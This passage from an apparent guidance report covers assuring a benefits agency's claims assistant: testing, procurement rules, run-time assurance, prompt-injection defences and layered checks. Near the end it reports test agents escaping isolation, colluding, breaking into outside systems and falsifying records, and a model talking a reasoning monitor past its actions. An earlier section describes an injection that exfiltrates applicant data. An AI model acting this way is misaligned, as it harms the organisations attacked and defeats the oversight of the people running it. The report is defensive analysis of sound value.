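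| Test | 2,995 files chosen at random from claims received between October 2025 and September 2026; two officers graded every draft |
| Result | No serious errors, which supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence |
| Weakest evidence | Only 150 of the files were handwritten, so the serious error rate on those could be as high as 2 percent |
| Attack testing | Four testers with a claimant's access spent 20 working days and made 20,000 automated attempts; none got a weak claim approved |
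| Known faults | Smaller mistakes in about 2 percent of summaries |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model, instructions, filters, search settings or scanning software; a new claim form or law; handwritten files above 8 percent of a month's total; a new type of claim |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, even if nothing has changed |
| Responsible people | The manager who runs the assistant and the official who accepted the risk, both by name |

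A vendor would be most tempted to leave out the row on weak evidence. Handwritten files made up 5 percent of the test. If the assistant made serious errors on 2 percent of them, these errors alone would use up the agency's entire allowance of 1 in 1,000 files overall. If the share of handwritten files doubled, so would these errors. The trigger of 8 percent leaves some room for monthly variation, though a cautious official could defend a lower figure.

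A trigger for retesting should be something people can observe, such as the number of handwritten files, which a clerk can count. "Retest if conditions change significantly" would be useless because nobody would know when to act on it.

### Recording a test so that another team can repeat it

An agency could write in its file, "Extensive testing on representative claims confirmed that the assistant meets our accuracy requirements." The sentence might be true, but a reader couldn't learn from it how many claims the testers used, who chose them, what counted as an error, or whether the agency set its requirements before seeing the results. A second team would have to design a new test, and if its results differed, nobody could explain why.

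For a repeatable test, the agency would keep:

- the full list of claims from which testers drew the sample, the method of drawing it, and the reason for every exclusion;
- the 2,995 files exactly as the assistant received them, stored securely because they contain medical and financial records;
- the model version, standing instructions, search settings and number of runs per file;
- the definition of a serious error and the graders' written instructions;
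- every draft, each officer's separate verdict, and the third officer's ruling where they disagreed;
- the pass criteria, with the date on which an official signed them.

With that record, a second team can regrade the saved drafts to check the graders, rerun the files to check the software, or draw a new sample from the same list to see whether the first was unusual. Rerunning takes the least staff time. If the recommendation changes on 40 of the 2,995 files, two officers can reread those files in about three and a half days each, but they would miss any new serious error that left the recommendation unchanged.

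Because the assistant's answers vary, the original testers should also run some files several times and record how often the recommendation changed. Without that figure, the second team could mistake ordinary variation for a change in the model.

### What OMB lets agencies ask for

OMB's main rules for buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. They don't cover the intelligence agencies, components of national security systems, or common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

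When practicable, the agency must disclose in the solicitation that a use is likely to be high-impact and tell vendors what documents it will need. OMB's example is enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. Contracts must also let agencies evaluate the system regularly, and vendors must provide the necessary access and time. A footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, but the actual definition, in M-25-21, uses "a principal basis". A contracting officer who relies on the footnote could wrongly decide that a use like the claims assistant is not high-impact.

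Agencies must use data they have defined themselves for independent evaluations. The data should resemble real cases as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to it. An agency that sends its test files to a rented model can't fully keep them from the vendor, so Vought suggests that agencies consider a test environment on government-owned systems.

An agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough that someone else can, "if practicable", verify or reproduce them. This is the strongest documentation requirement in OMB's rules. The benefits agency should include the list of items from the repeatable test in its solicitation, so the vendor can't argue later about what "detailed enough" means.

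OMB added rules for language models in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". The order requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Every solicitation for a language model must now request at least four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
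2. a model card, system card or data card, or some combination, since vendors rarely produce all of them;
3. tutorials, guides or similar help for users;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

An agency may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, bias test results and methods, details of training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. But OMB wants these requests to focus on truthfulness and neutrality. M-25-22 gives agencies a firmer basis for asking how well a model performs a task, such as handling medical letters.

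OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents agencies from using backdoor detectors that analyse parameters. Vought acknowledges that a company reselling a model can obtain only what the developer is willing to share. The reseller should still be able to disclose its own additions, such as filters and further training.

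Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum supports both points, since the minimum list can consist entirely of documents the developer wrote, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and before extending them at the latest. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

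### GSA's contract clause

GSA turned some of these expectations into contract language in September 2026. Its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that officials can use before formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause covers new GSA solicitations and the contracts that result from them, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

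GSA also runs a catalogue of preapproved vendors that other agencies order from, and is adding the clause to those contracts. If the benefits agency orders its assistant from the catalogue, the clause will probably apply. If it signs its own contract elsewhere, it would have to copy the terms it wants into that contract.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the terms that matter most for assurance. The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft would have allowed a suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems. An agency can now suspend a model before investigating, provided its officers can still decide claims without the AI assistant.

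Contractors must also report certain events. The deadlines come from Will and from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026):

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| The contractor adds or replaces a language model | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| The model's developer withdraws it | 5 business days after the developer announces this |
| A material change worsens bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness | 7 calendar days |
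| The contractor materially violates the clause | 72 hours after it learns of the violation |
| A security incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

If the vendor changes the assistant and takes the full seven days to report it, the assistant will have drafted about 4,000 recommendations in a busy office by then. If the change raised the serious error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, about 40 of those drafts would contain a serious error instead of four.

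The duty also depends on the contractor noticing that something got worse and judging the change material. Suppose an update makes a system better at reading typed forms but worse at reading handwritten ones. If average performance rises, the vendor could honestly conclude that it has nothing to report. The agency should ask for notice of every change that would trigger a retest under its own label, so that the vendor does not decide which changes are material. M-25-22 supports such a term, because OMB tells agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components.

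For systems that search records or work in several steps, the contractor must provide an audit trail and a summary of the recorded steps. MeriTalk notes that the contractor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. An auditor could see, for example, that the system opened page 14 of a file, but not whether that page influenced its recommendation.

Two details could make a test hard to repeat. The government owns its inputs and the model's outputs, but GSA's definition of outputs excludes metadata and logs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The agency should therefore negotiate access to detailed logs separately. The contractor must also delete government data and custom versions of the model when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If a claimant's appeal is still pending, this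 could destroy the only copy of the system that produced the draft.

Contractors need not pass on the clause's requirements about foreign origin, ownership and control to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and data, or to suppliers of other open-source components. Models with only their parameters published don't qualify for this exception. The government can still test or suspend a fully open model, and the agency can't tell from published code how well the model handles its claims.

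### What vendors opposed and what GSA changed

GSA's first draft of the clause, in March 2026, covered any contract for "AI capabilities" and banned components made or controlled by non-US companies. It would also have let the government use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. After industry protests, GSA limited the June version to language models that process government data and replaced the ban with a preference for American systems. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* adds that contractors gained protection for trade secrets in the documents they hand over, and a chance to fix problems before GSA could terminate a contract for cause.

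Vendors still objected to the June draft. It applied whenever a language model would process government data, so it might have covered a contractor's own office software. It also imposed separate duties on model developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely accepted both points. The final clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and contractors pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The change spares companies that never handle that data, but it can weaken assurance. If the vendor runs another company's model on its own computers, that company may have no duty under the clause to explain what it changed in a new version. The vendor remains responsible to the agency but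 may not know what changed.

GSA also replaced most of the language on ideological neutrality with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still supply documents and test methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

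The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms, which vendors consider incompatible with rules meant to bring government purchasing closer to ordinary business practice. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told FedScoop that several provisions could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Companies might well avoid a market whose terms they can't meet, but if a vendor's standard terms restrict testing, the agency would be relying on a product it can't properly check.

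### What agencies have on file

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined five high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select work. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Only one of the five had documented data-quality testing.

Program managers and data scientists told the auditors that their teams had checked the data and judged it fit for use. They may well be right, but for four of the systems nobody outside those teams can confirm it. This is a serious concern because the internal web page for the data warehouse that feeds these systems has a warning not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions. A datasheet would have shown that warning to anyone building a model with the data.

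The IRS had 225 AI uses in its inventory, so five are too few to show how common the problem is. Part of the cause was at a higher level than the teams. The research office responsible said that it still had no implementation guidance from the Treasury in July 2026. The IRS introduced standard data-quality procedures that month and promised to finish the missing assessments by November.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one every year. Hansen, a MeriTalk reporter, writes that officials told GAO they had believed no system qualified, though at least one did. They had compiled an internal inventory in 2024 but not released it. They couldn't fully explain the gap, and blamed staff turnover and a lack of documentation. The agency released its first public inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses of AI.

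Agencies also lose what they learn from one purchase to the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons learned, because their policies didn't require it. GSA was also responsible for building the website where agencies are meant to share such lessons. The 13 purchases don't represent all federal AI contracts, but these four large buyers could have helped others avoid repeating their mistakes in writing contract terms on testing and data rights. All four agreed to change their policies.

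Vendors may be disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

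The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't show that the same developers became 18 points less open. The index measures disclosure, not quality, and a developer may give a customer documents that it doesn't publish. But IBM's score makes it hard for competitors to argue that nobody in their business could disclose more.

### When paperwork replaces evidence

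A common criticism of all these records is that agencies produce documents instead of finding out whether their systems work. An office under pressure can fill in an impact assessment in a week, far less time than it needs to grade 2,995 files. Managers can also count completed forms more easily than they can judge a test. A long record may then reassure the official who signs it even if it contains no test results from the agency's own claims.

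The IRS findings show the opposite problem. If IRS staff did test the data, the tests lost most of their value because nobody wrote them down. Another team couldn't check the work, and a successor would have to start again.

The criticism applies most to records that contain only assertions. It hardly applies to the saved drafts and individual verdicts from a repeatable test, because those are evidence. An agency with little time should give priority to keeping them and shorten the descriptive documents. It could drop any field that nobody has used to make a decision, unless OMB requires it.

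The agency can also test its own records with little effort. It could choose ten factual statements at random from the assurance case and ask someone who took no part in the work to find the evidence for each within a day. A single failed search would be a reason to look further. Even if all ten succeeded, the agency could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of the statements lack evidence.

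## Designing the system so that a failure does limited harm

A claims assistant that passes all these tests will still fail sometimes. At the error rate the agency has accepted, about 200 drafts a year contain a serious error, and a red team can't rule out an attack it didn't try. The agency therefore has to limit the harm that one bad draft or one successful prompt injection can do. Those limits depend mostly on the ordinary software around the model, which the agency can inspect and change even if it rents the model.

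### Checks around each component

The NSCAI wanted agencies to build systems whose components check both the data they receive and the data they pass on. It also called for monitors to detect anomalies, a way of handling the resulting errors, and aggressive stress testing.

For the claims assistant, ordinary software can check the incoming files to confirm that the scanner produced as many pages as the claimant uploaded and that the claimant's name appears on each pay record. Before a draft reaches an officer, another program can check that the recommendation is one of the three allowed and that every amount in the summary appears on the page it cites. The check on amounts would catch an invented figure, but not a real figure from the wrong employer.

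A monitor tracks changes in the assistant's output across many files. If the assistant normally recommends refusal in 30 percent of cases and one morning the share is 60 percent, the system should hold the drafts and send the files to officers until someone finds the cause. The agency has to agree on that response in advance, because otherwise the assistant keeps running after the alarm.

In a stress test, the agency might submit a 900-page file, send ten times the usual number of claims, or switch off the scanning service halfway through a batch. Testers should look at how the assistant fails as well as when. An error message delays an officer, but a summary that covers only the first 50 pages and looks complete could cause a claimant to lose their benefits.

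The NSCAI warned that monitors need protection against espionage and tampering, and that new sensors and instruments can introduce vulnerabilities. A monitor that reads every claim file is an attractive target because one stolen login would expose them all. The agency should give the monitor permission to read files but not change them, and store its logs where the assistant cannot write.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

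Aerospace engineers use a stricter version of this idea, called run-time assurance. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how others have since extended it to autonomous systems, including self-driving cars.

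*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out the parts. A complex controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action. A backup controller continuously computes a safe alternative. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a boundary, and decision logic sends one of the two actions to the aircraft. The rule, as given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), amounts to this:

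applied action = *d* if the predicted next state is in *C*; otherwise *b*

Here *d* is the complex controller's action, *b* is the backup's, and *C* is the set of safe states. *C* must exclude crashes and any state from which the backup can no longer prevent one.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, the monitor checks ten times a second, and the escape manoeuvre takes 250 metres of height. At 265 metres, the aircraft will be at 255 metres by the next check and could still recover, so the complex controller stays in charge. At 255 metres, waiting for the next check would leave the aircraft at 245 metres, too low to recover, so the system switches to the backup immediately.

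If the aircraft starts in *C*, then at each step it either stays there or switches to a backup controller that can keep it safe. This holds whatever the complex controller does, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers have to verify only the backup, the prediction and the switch.

Fighter aircraft use such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to avoid flying into the ground. Its backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The controller the system overrides is normally the pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

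*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. The backup takes over too late if they make this region too large, and keeps interrupting a controller that was doing well if they make it too small. Some designs avoid the need to verify the backup beforehand by repeatedly computing the path it would take and storing the latest safe one.

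### Why office work rarely fits the pattern

Run-time assurance needs a boundary that software can check and a safe fallback. Height above the ground can be measured, but no instrument measures how close a summary is to misleading an officer. Software that could reliably detect every misleading summary would have to interpret the file at least as accurately as the assistant is supposed to.

Stopping the assistant can also harm claimants, who may be waiting for rent money. Sending their files to officers working without it is better, but the agency needs enough officers. To decide 800 claims a day, it needs about 27 officers if each decides 30 with the assistant, and about 67 if each decides 12 without it. An agency that has cut its staff to 27 can decide only 324 claims a day when the assistant stops.

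A system with a good safety filter may still not be useful. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that most filters for vehicles prevent collisions and similar dangers without checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Similarly, sending every claim to an officer would prevent all the assistant's errors but save no time.

But some parts of the agency's work have limits that a program can check. For example, it can check whether a payment exceeds the legal maximum, whether it is going to the account on record, and whether an officer approved it. The agency can enforce strict limits on payments while the system runs and use weaker checks for summaries.

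### Limiting what an agent can do

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides defences against prompt injection into three groups: training the model to resist injected instructions, filtering or marking the text it receives, and restricting the system from outside the model. Training and filtering generally rely on learned behaviour, so they offer no firm guarantee. Restrictions outside the model can hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

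The most basic restriction is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. If the claims assistant can open only the current claimant's file, an injected instruction can't make it reveal another's. Shared logins undermine this because each component also gets the permissions that the others need.

Network isolation restricts which other computers the assistant can contact. It must also cover indirect routes, such as a shared service that can reach the internet. It does not prevent misuse of a permitted channel. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that an agent allowed to send email can still send private data in a plausible message.

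An agency can require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, propose three tiers. Reading open data needs only a basic check of where the request's data came from. A change within the user's own environment needs a quick confirmation if it depends on untrusted text. Sending email, transferring money and other irreversible actions need full checks and approval through more than one means of identification. They limit confirmations to the upper tiers because people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading. They report no trial of these tiers with claims staff, so the agency would have to find out how many requests its officers can review carefully.

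Rate and spending limits restrict the damage when other safeguards fail. If the payment system stops for review after $50,000 of increases in a day, an undetected attack over a three-day weekend can cost at most $150,000, however many claims the attacker controls. The same limit will delay payments to honest claimants when a factory closes and hundreds of people apply at once, so the agency needs staff who can review held payments quickly.

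### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines several of these restrictions. Suppose an officer asks an agent to check a claimant's pay records and send the standard request to the employer if a month is missing. Following the account in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL would work like this:

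1. A "privileged" language model sees the officer's request but not the pay records. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the pay records and returns the months and amounts. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that the employer's address must come from the agency's own database.

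Peters-Gill and colleagues call this security property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new step. An instruction hidden in a pay record might make the quarantined model report that March is missing. The agent would send an unnecessary request, but it couldn't email the file to a stranger because the program has no step that does so.

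The property doesn't guarantee that the extracted values are true. Policies can stop a false value from reaching certain actions, but someone has to write a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that the policies become hard to manage across hundreds of tools. They also point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and doesn't inspect the final output. A hidden sentence such as "staff have already verified this claim" could end up in a summary and mislead the officer who reads it.

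CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Tallam and Miller report that it finished 67 percent of the tasks on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that CAISI used in its hijacking tests. Undefended agents also fail some of these tasks, so CaMeL accounts for only part of the shortfall. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the comparison, and they ran CaMeL through an adapter that may have affected its score. Because the two estimates differ so widely, the agency should measure the reduction on its own claims.

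The design also needs more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents used 1.88 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as undefended agents. A competing design used 29.6 times as many because it consulted the planning model again at every step. False content on the screen could still mislead the CaMeL agents within a permitted plan, and checks broad enough to catch more of it also interfered with legitimate tasks.

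### When one agent instructs another

A vendor might build the claims assistant from several agents, one to search records, one to write summaries and one to send letters. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not necessarily protect the whole system.

In one demonstration, an agent retrieved job applicants' information from a database containing a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent correctly treated the information as untrusted, but then included a summary of it in a request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

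The researchers call this "boundary laundering". To address it, they pass instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that data never arrives as part of a command. In their larger tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. The last improvement may matter more than its size suggests, because the 0.2 percent is an average over a benchmark, not the success rate of an attack designed for the gap. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the extra protection, though the loss was smaller with the strongest models.

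### A claims assistant that cannot change a payment

Suppose the vendor's first version reads a claimant's documents, fills in the payment amount and bank account, and sends both to the payment system when an officer clicks "approve". An injection in a medical letter could then change where the money goes. The agency can redesign the assistant as follows:

1. The model that reads documents has no tools. It receives one claimant's pages and returns a summary, a recommendation and a fixed form with dates, employers, amounts and page numbers.
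2. An officer makes the decision and confirms each figure that affects the payment against the original page.
3. Ordinary software calculates the payment from the confirmed figures and the legal formula. The payment system accepts amounts from no other source.
4. The money goes to the account already on the claimant's record. The assistant cannot edit that record, and staff confirm any change of account using contact details the agency held before the request.
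5. The assistant's computer can reach the scanner and the stores for files and drafts, but not the payment system or the internet.
6. The payment system enforces the legal maximum and the daily limit on increases, whatever the officer or the assistant submits.

The agency can now claim that text in an uploaded document cannot reach the payment system except as a figure an officer has confirmed. That claim is much easier to test than one about the model's error rate. Technicians can list every account that has permission to submit payments, check that the assistant's account isn't among them, and try to submit a payment from the assistant's computer. They should repeat these checks after every software change, because one mistaken permission would make the claim false.

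An attacker can still try to influence the officer. An injection might change the assistant's recommendation from refusal to approval, or put a false income on the form, which the officer would miss without comparing it with the page. The agency could make this harder by having officers type the deciding figures before they see the assistant's, and having software compare the two. At five figures a file and ten seconds each, an officer with 30 files a day would spend about 25 minutes on this. The check protects the figures, but the judgement about whether a claimant is fit to work still depends on how carefully the officer reads the evidence.

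NIST is preparing guidance that should eventually help agencies choose such controls. Its catalogue of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, already covers access permissions and network boundaries in general. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which had "AI" in its title until October 2026, plans overlays for five uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and systems of several agents. In October the project listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion draft from NIST (2026) on predictive AI, such as a fraud score. An agency designing a claims assistant therefore has to select controls from the general catalogue and record its reasons.

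### The arithmetic of layers

Agencies often add a second check because the first misses some errors. Suppose the claims assistant produces 10,000 drafts with serious errors over many years, and each of two checks misses 5 percent of the faulty drafts it reviews. The first check misses 500. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 25 of those, or 0.25 percent of the original 10,000.

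Now suppose that a faded scan causes both checks to miss the same 50 drafts, a tenth of each one's misses. Each check also misses 450 of the other 9,950. If those misses are independent, both checks miss about 20 of the same drafts (450 × 450 / 9,950). In total, about 70 drafts, or 0.7 percent, get past both checks, almost three times as many as the simple calculation suggests.

| Share of each check's misses that all the checks have in common | Bad drafts that get past two checks | Bad drafts that get past three checks |
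|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | about 1 |
| A tenth | about 70 | about 51 |
| Half | about 256 | about 250 |
| All | 500 | 500 |

Adding a third check of the same kind helps little once most of the remaining misses are shared by the first two. If a tenth of the misses are shared, no number of similar checks will bring the total below 50. The agency would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a program that compares reported income with tax records, than from another language model that reads the same scan.

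*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) recommended protecting advanced models with several defensive measures that fail in independent ways, so that a common cause would not defeat them all at once.

The agency can estimate the overlap by planting 1,000 serious errors and counting how many get past both checks. It should expect two or three to get through if the checks are independent, and about seven if a tenth of their misses are shared. But the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and the overlap may be much larger for deliberate attacks.

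### How OpenAI's isolation failed

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how such limits fail. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Agents running on the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

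According to OpenAI, the agents had no direct internet access but could reach a shared internal service that supplied software. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Many tasks also used the same login for the service, and agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for each other there. The network limit failed because it depended on the service being secure, and the shared login weakened the separation between agents.

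Monitoring detected some of this in time. On 27 June an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing the service, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the record as a failure to act on several warnings.

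OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds. These changes follow the logic of Simplex, because the system moves to the safe option unless someone can show that continuing is safe. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that is a judgement made with hindsight. The June alert also shows that a warning doesn't help if the people who receive it let the run continue.

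METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified the record in some places, on a small scale. An agency should therefore record its agents' actions from outside the computers the agents control, as the NSCAI's warning about monitors implies.

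METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They didn't examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so the account of the missed alerts comes mainly from the company.

### What Anthropic's evaluations lacked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out.

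Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If such events occurred independently at that rate, a test of 2,995 runs would have an 88 percent chance of finding none. The true rate may have been higher, because the search missed some runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the runs began, there was no monitoring that could have stopped the models in real time, and the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic now expects outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to stop any run that goes beyond its scope. The benefits agency should likewise test the isolation by trying to reach the internet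 from the assistant's computer, rather than rely on a statement in the model's instructions that it has no access.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a set that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident. In that incident, the model had argued that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and the monitors accepted the argument. This is the kind of shared miss described in the table. If the agency uses a second model to check the claims assistant, that model should examine the claim file rather than rely on the assistant's explanation.

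METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently. For now, the details come from Anthropic. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but it later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

All these models were carrying out hacking exercises with some safeguards removed, so the incidents don't show how often an office assistant would exceed its permissions. But they are evidence that a model may look for another way to finish a task it cannot complete as intended. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. The benefits agency should therefore let the claims assistant return a file with the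 answer "cannot determine", and send that file to an officer. The assistant would then have a permitted way to stop if, for example, a pay record is missing.

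## Deciding to deploy, monitoring and withdrawing a system

Once the benefits agency has tested the claims assistant and blocked its access to the payment system, an official has to accept the remaining risk. Vought requires that, before signing, the official receive any comments the independent reviewer made on the impact assessment.

### Combining unlike evidence

The official has an upper bound on an error rate, a list of failed attacks, a set of records and a list of permissions. No formula turns these into one score. Checking each criterion separately is safer, because a good result on one then can't offset a failure on another.

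Strong evidence on one point can make up for weaker evidence on another when both concern the same harm. Because the assistant can't submit payments, the official can accept more doubt about whether a prompt injection could make it try to redirect money. That restriction doesn't protect a claimant who loses benefits because of a misleading summary.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The evidence covers every intended use, the remaining harm is acceptable, and the agency could manage without the assistant |
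| Deploy with restrictions | The evidence is strong for some files and weak for others, and staff can tell them apart |
| Pilot | Only real work can answer an important question, such as how carefully officers check drafts in a busy week |
| Refuse | The assistant failed a criterion, and no change in design would contain the harm |

A three-month pilot in an office that handles a tenth of the agency's claims would cover about 5,000 files. The agency would learn a lot about its officers but little about rare errors, since it would expect to see only five cases of an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 files.

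### How people use AI advice

Officers decide the claims, so the official also needs to know how well officers work with the assistant. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt-collection cases with or without an assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the court filings. Every student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

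Students who used the assistant got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right and took 25.9 percent less time. The largest gains came on tasks such as finding a payment date, where checking an answer is quicker than searching for it. The claims assistant should help similarly with pay records, but perhaps less with judging whether someone is fit to work.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong advice on points that unaided students had judged correctly. The whole study took four hours, but Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop over weeks or months. They plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court.

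In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Of these caseworkers, 94 also saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 percent.

Caseworkers scored 49 percent unaided, an average of 57.1 percent with the least accurate group of chatbots, and 76.3 percent with the most accurate. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected good advice, scoring only 65 percent on hard questions even when every suggestion was correct. The participants help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims, so the agency's officers might do better.

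Officers who often override the assistant may not be checking it carefully. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5 percent of trials, but the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. When the advice was more detailed and included explanations, the share of trials in which participants followed good advice or rejected bad advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The share rose because participants followed the advice more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

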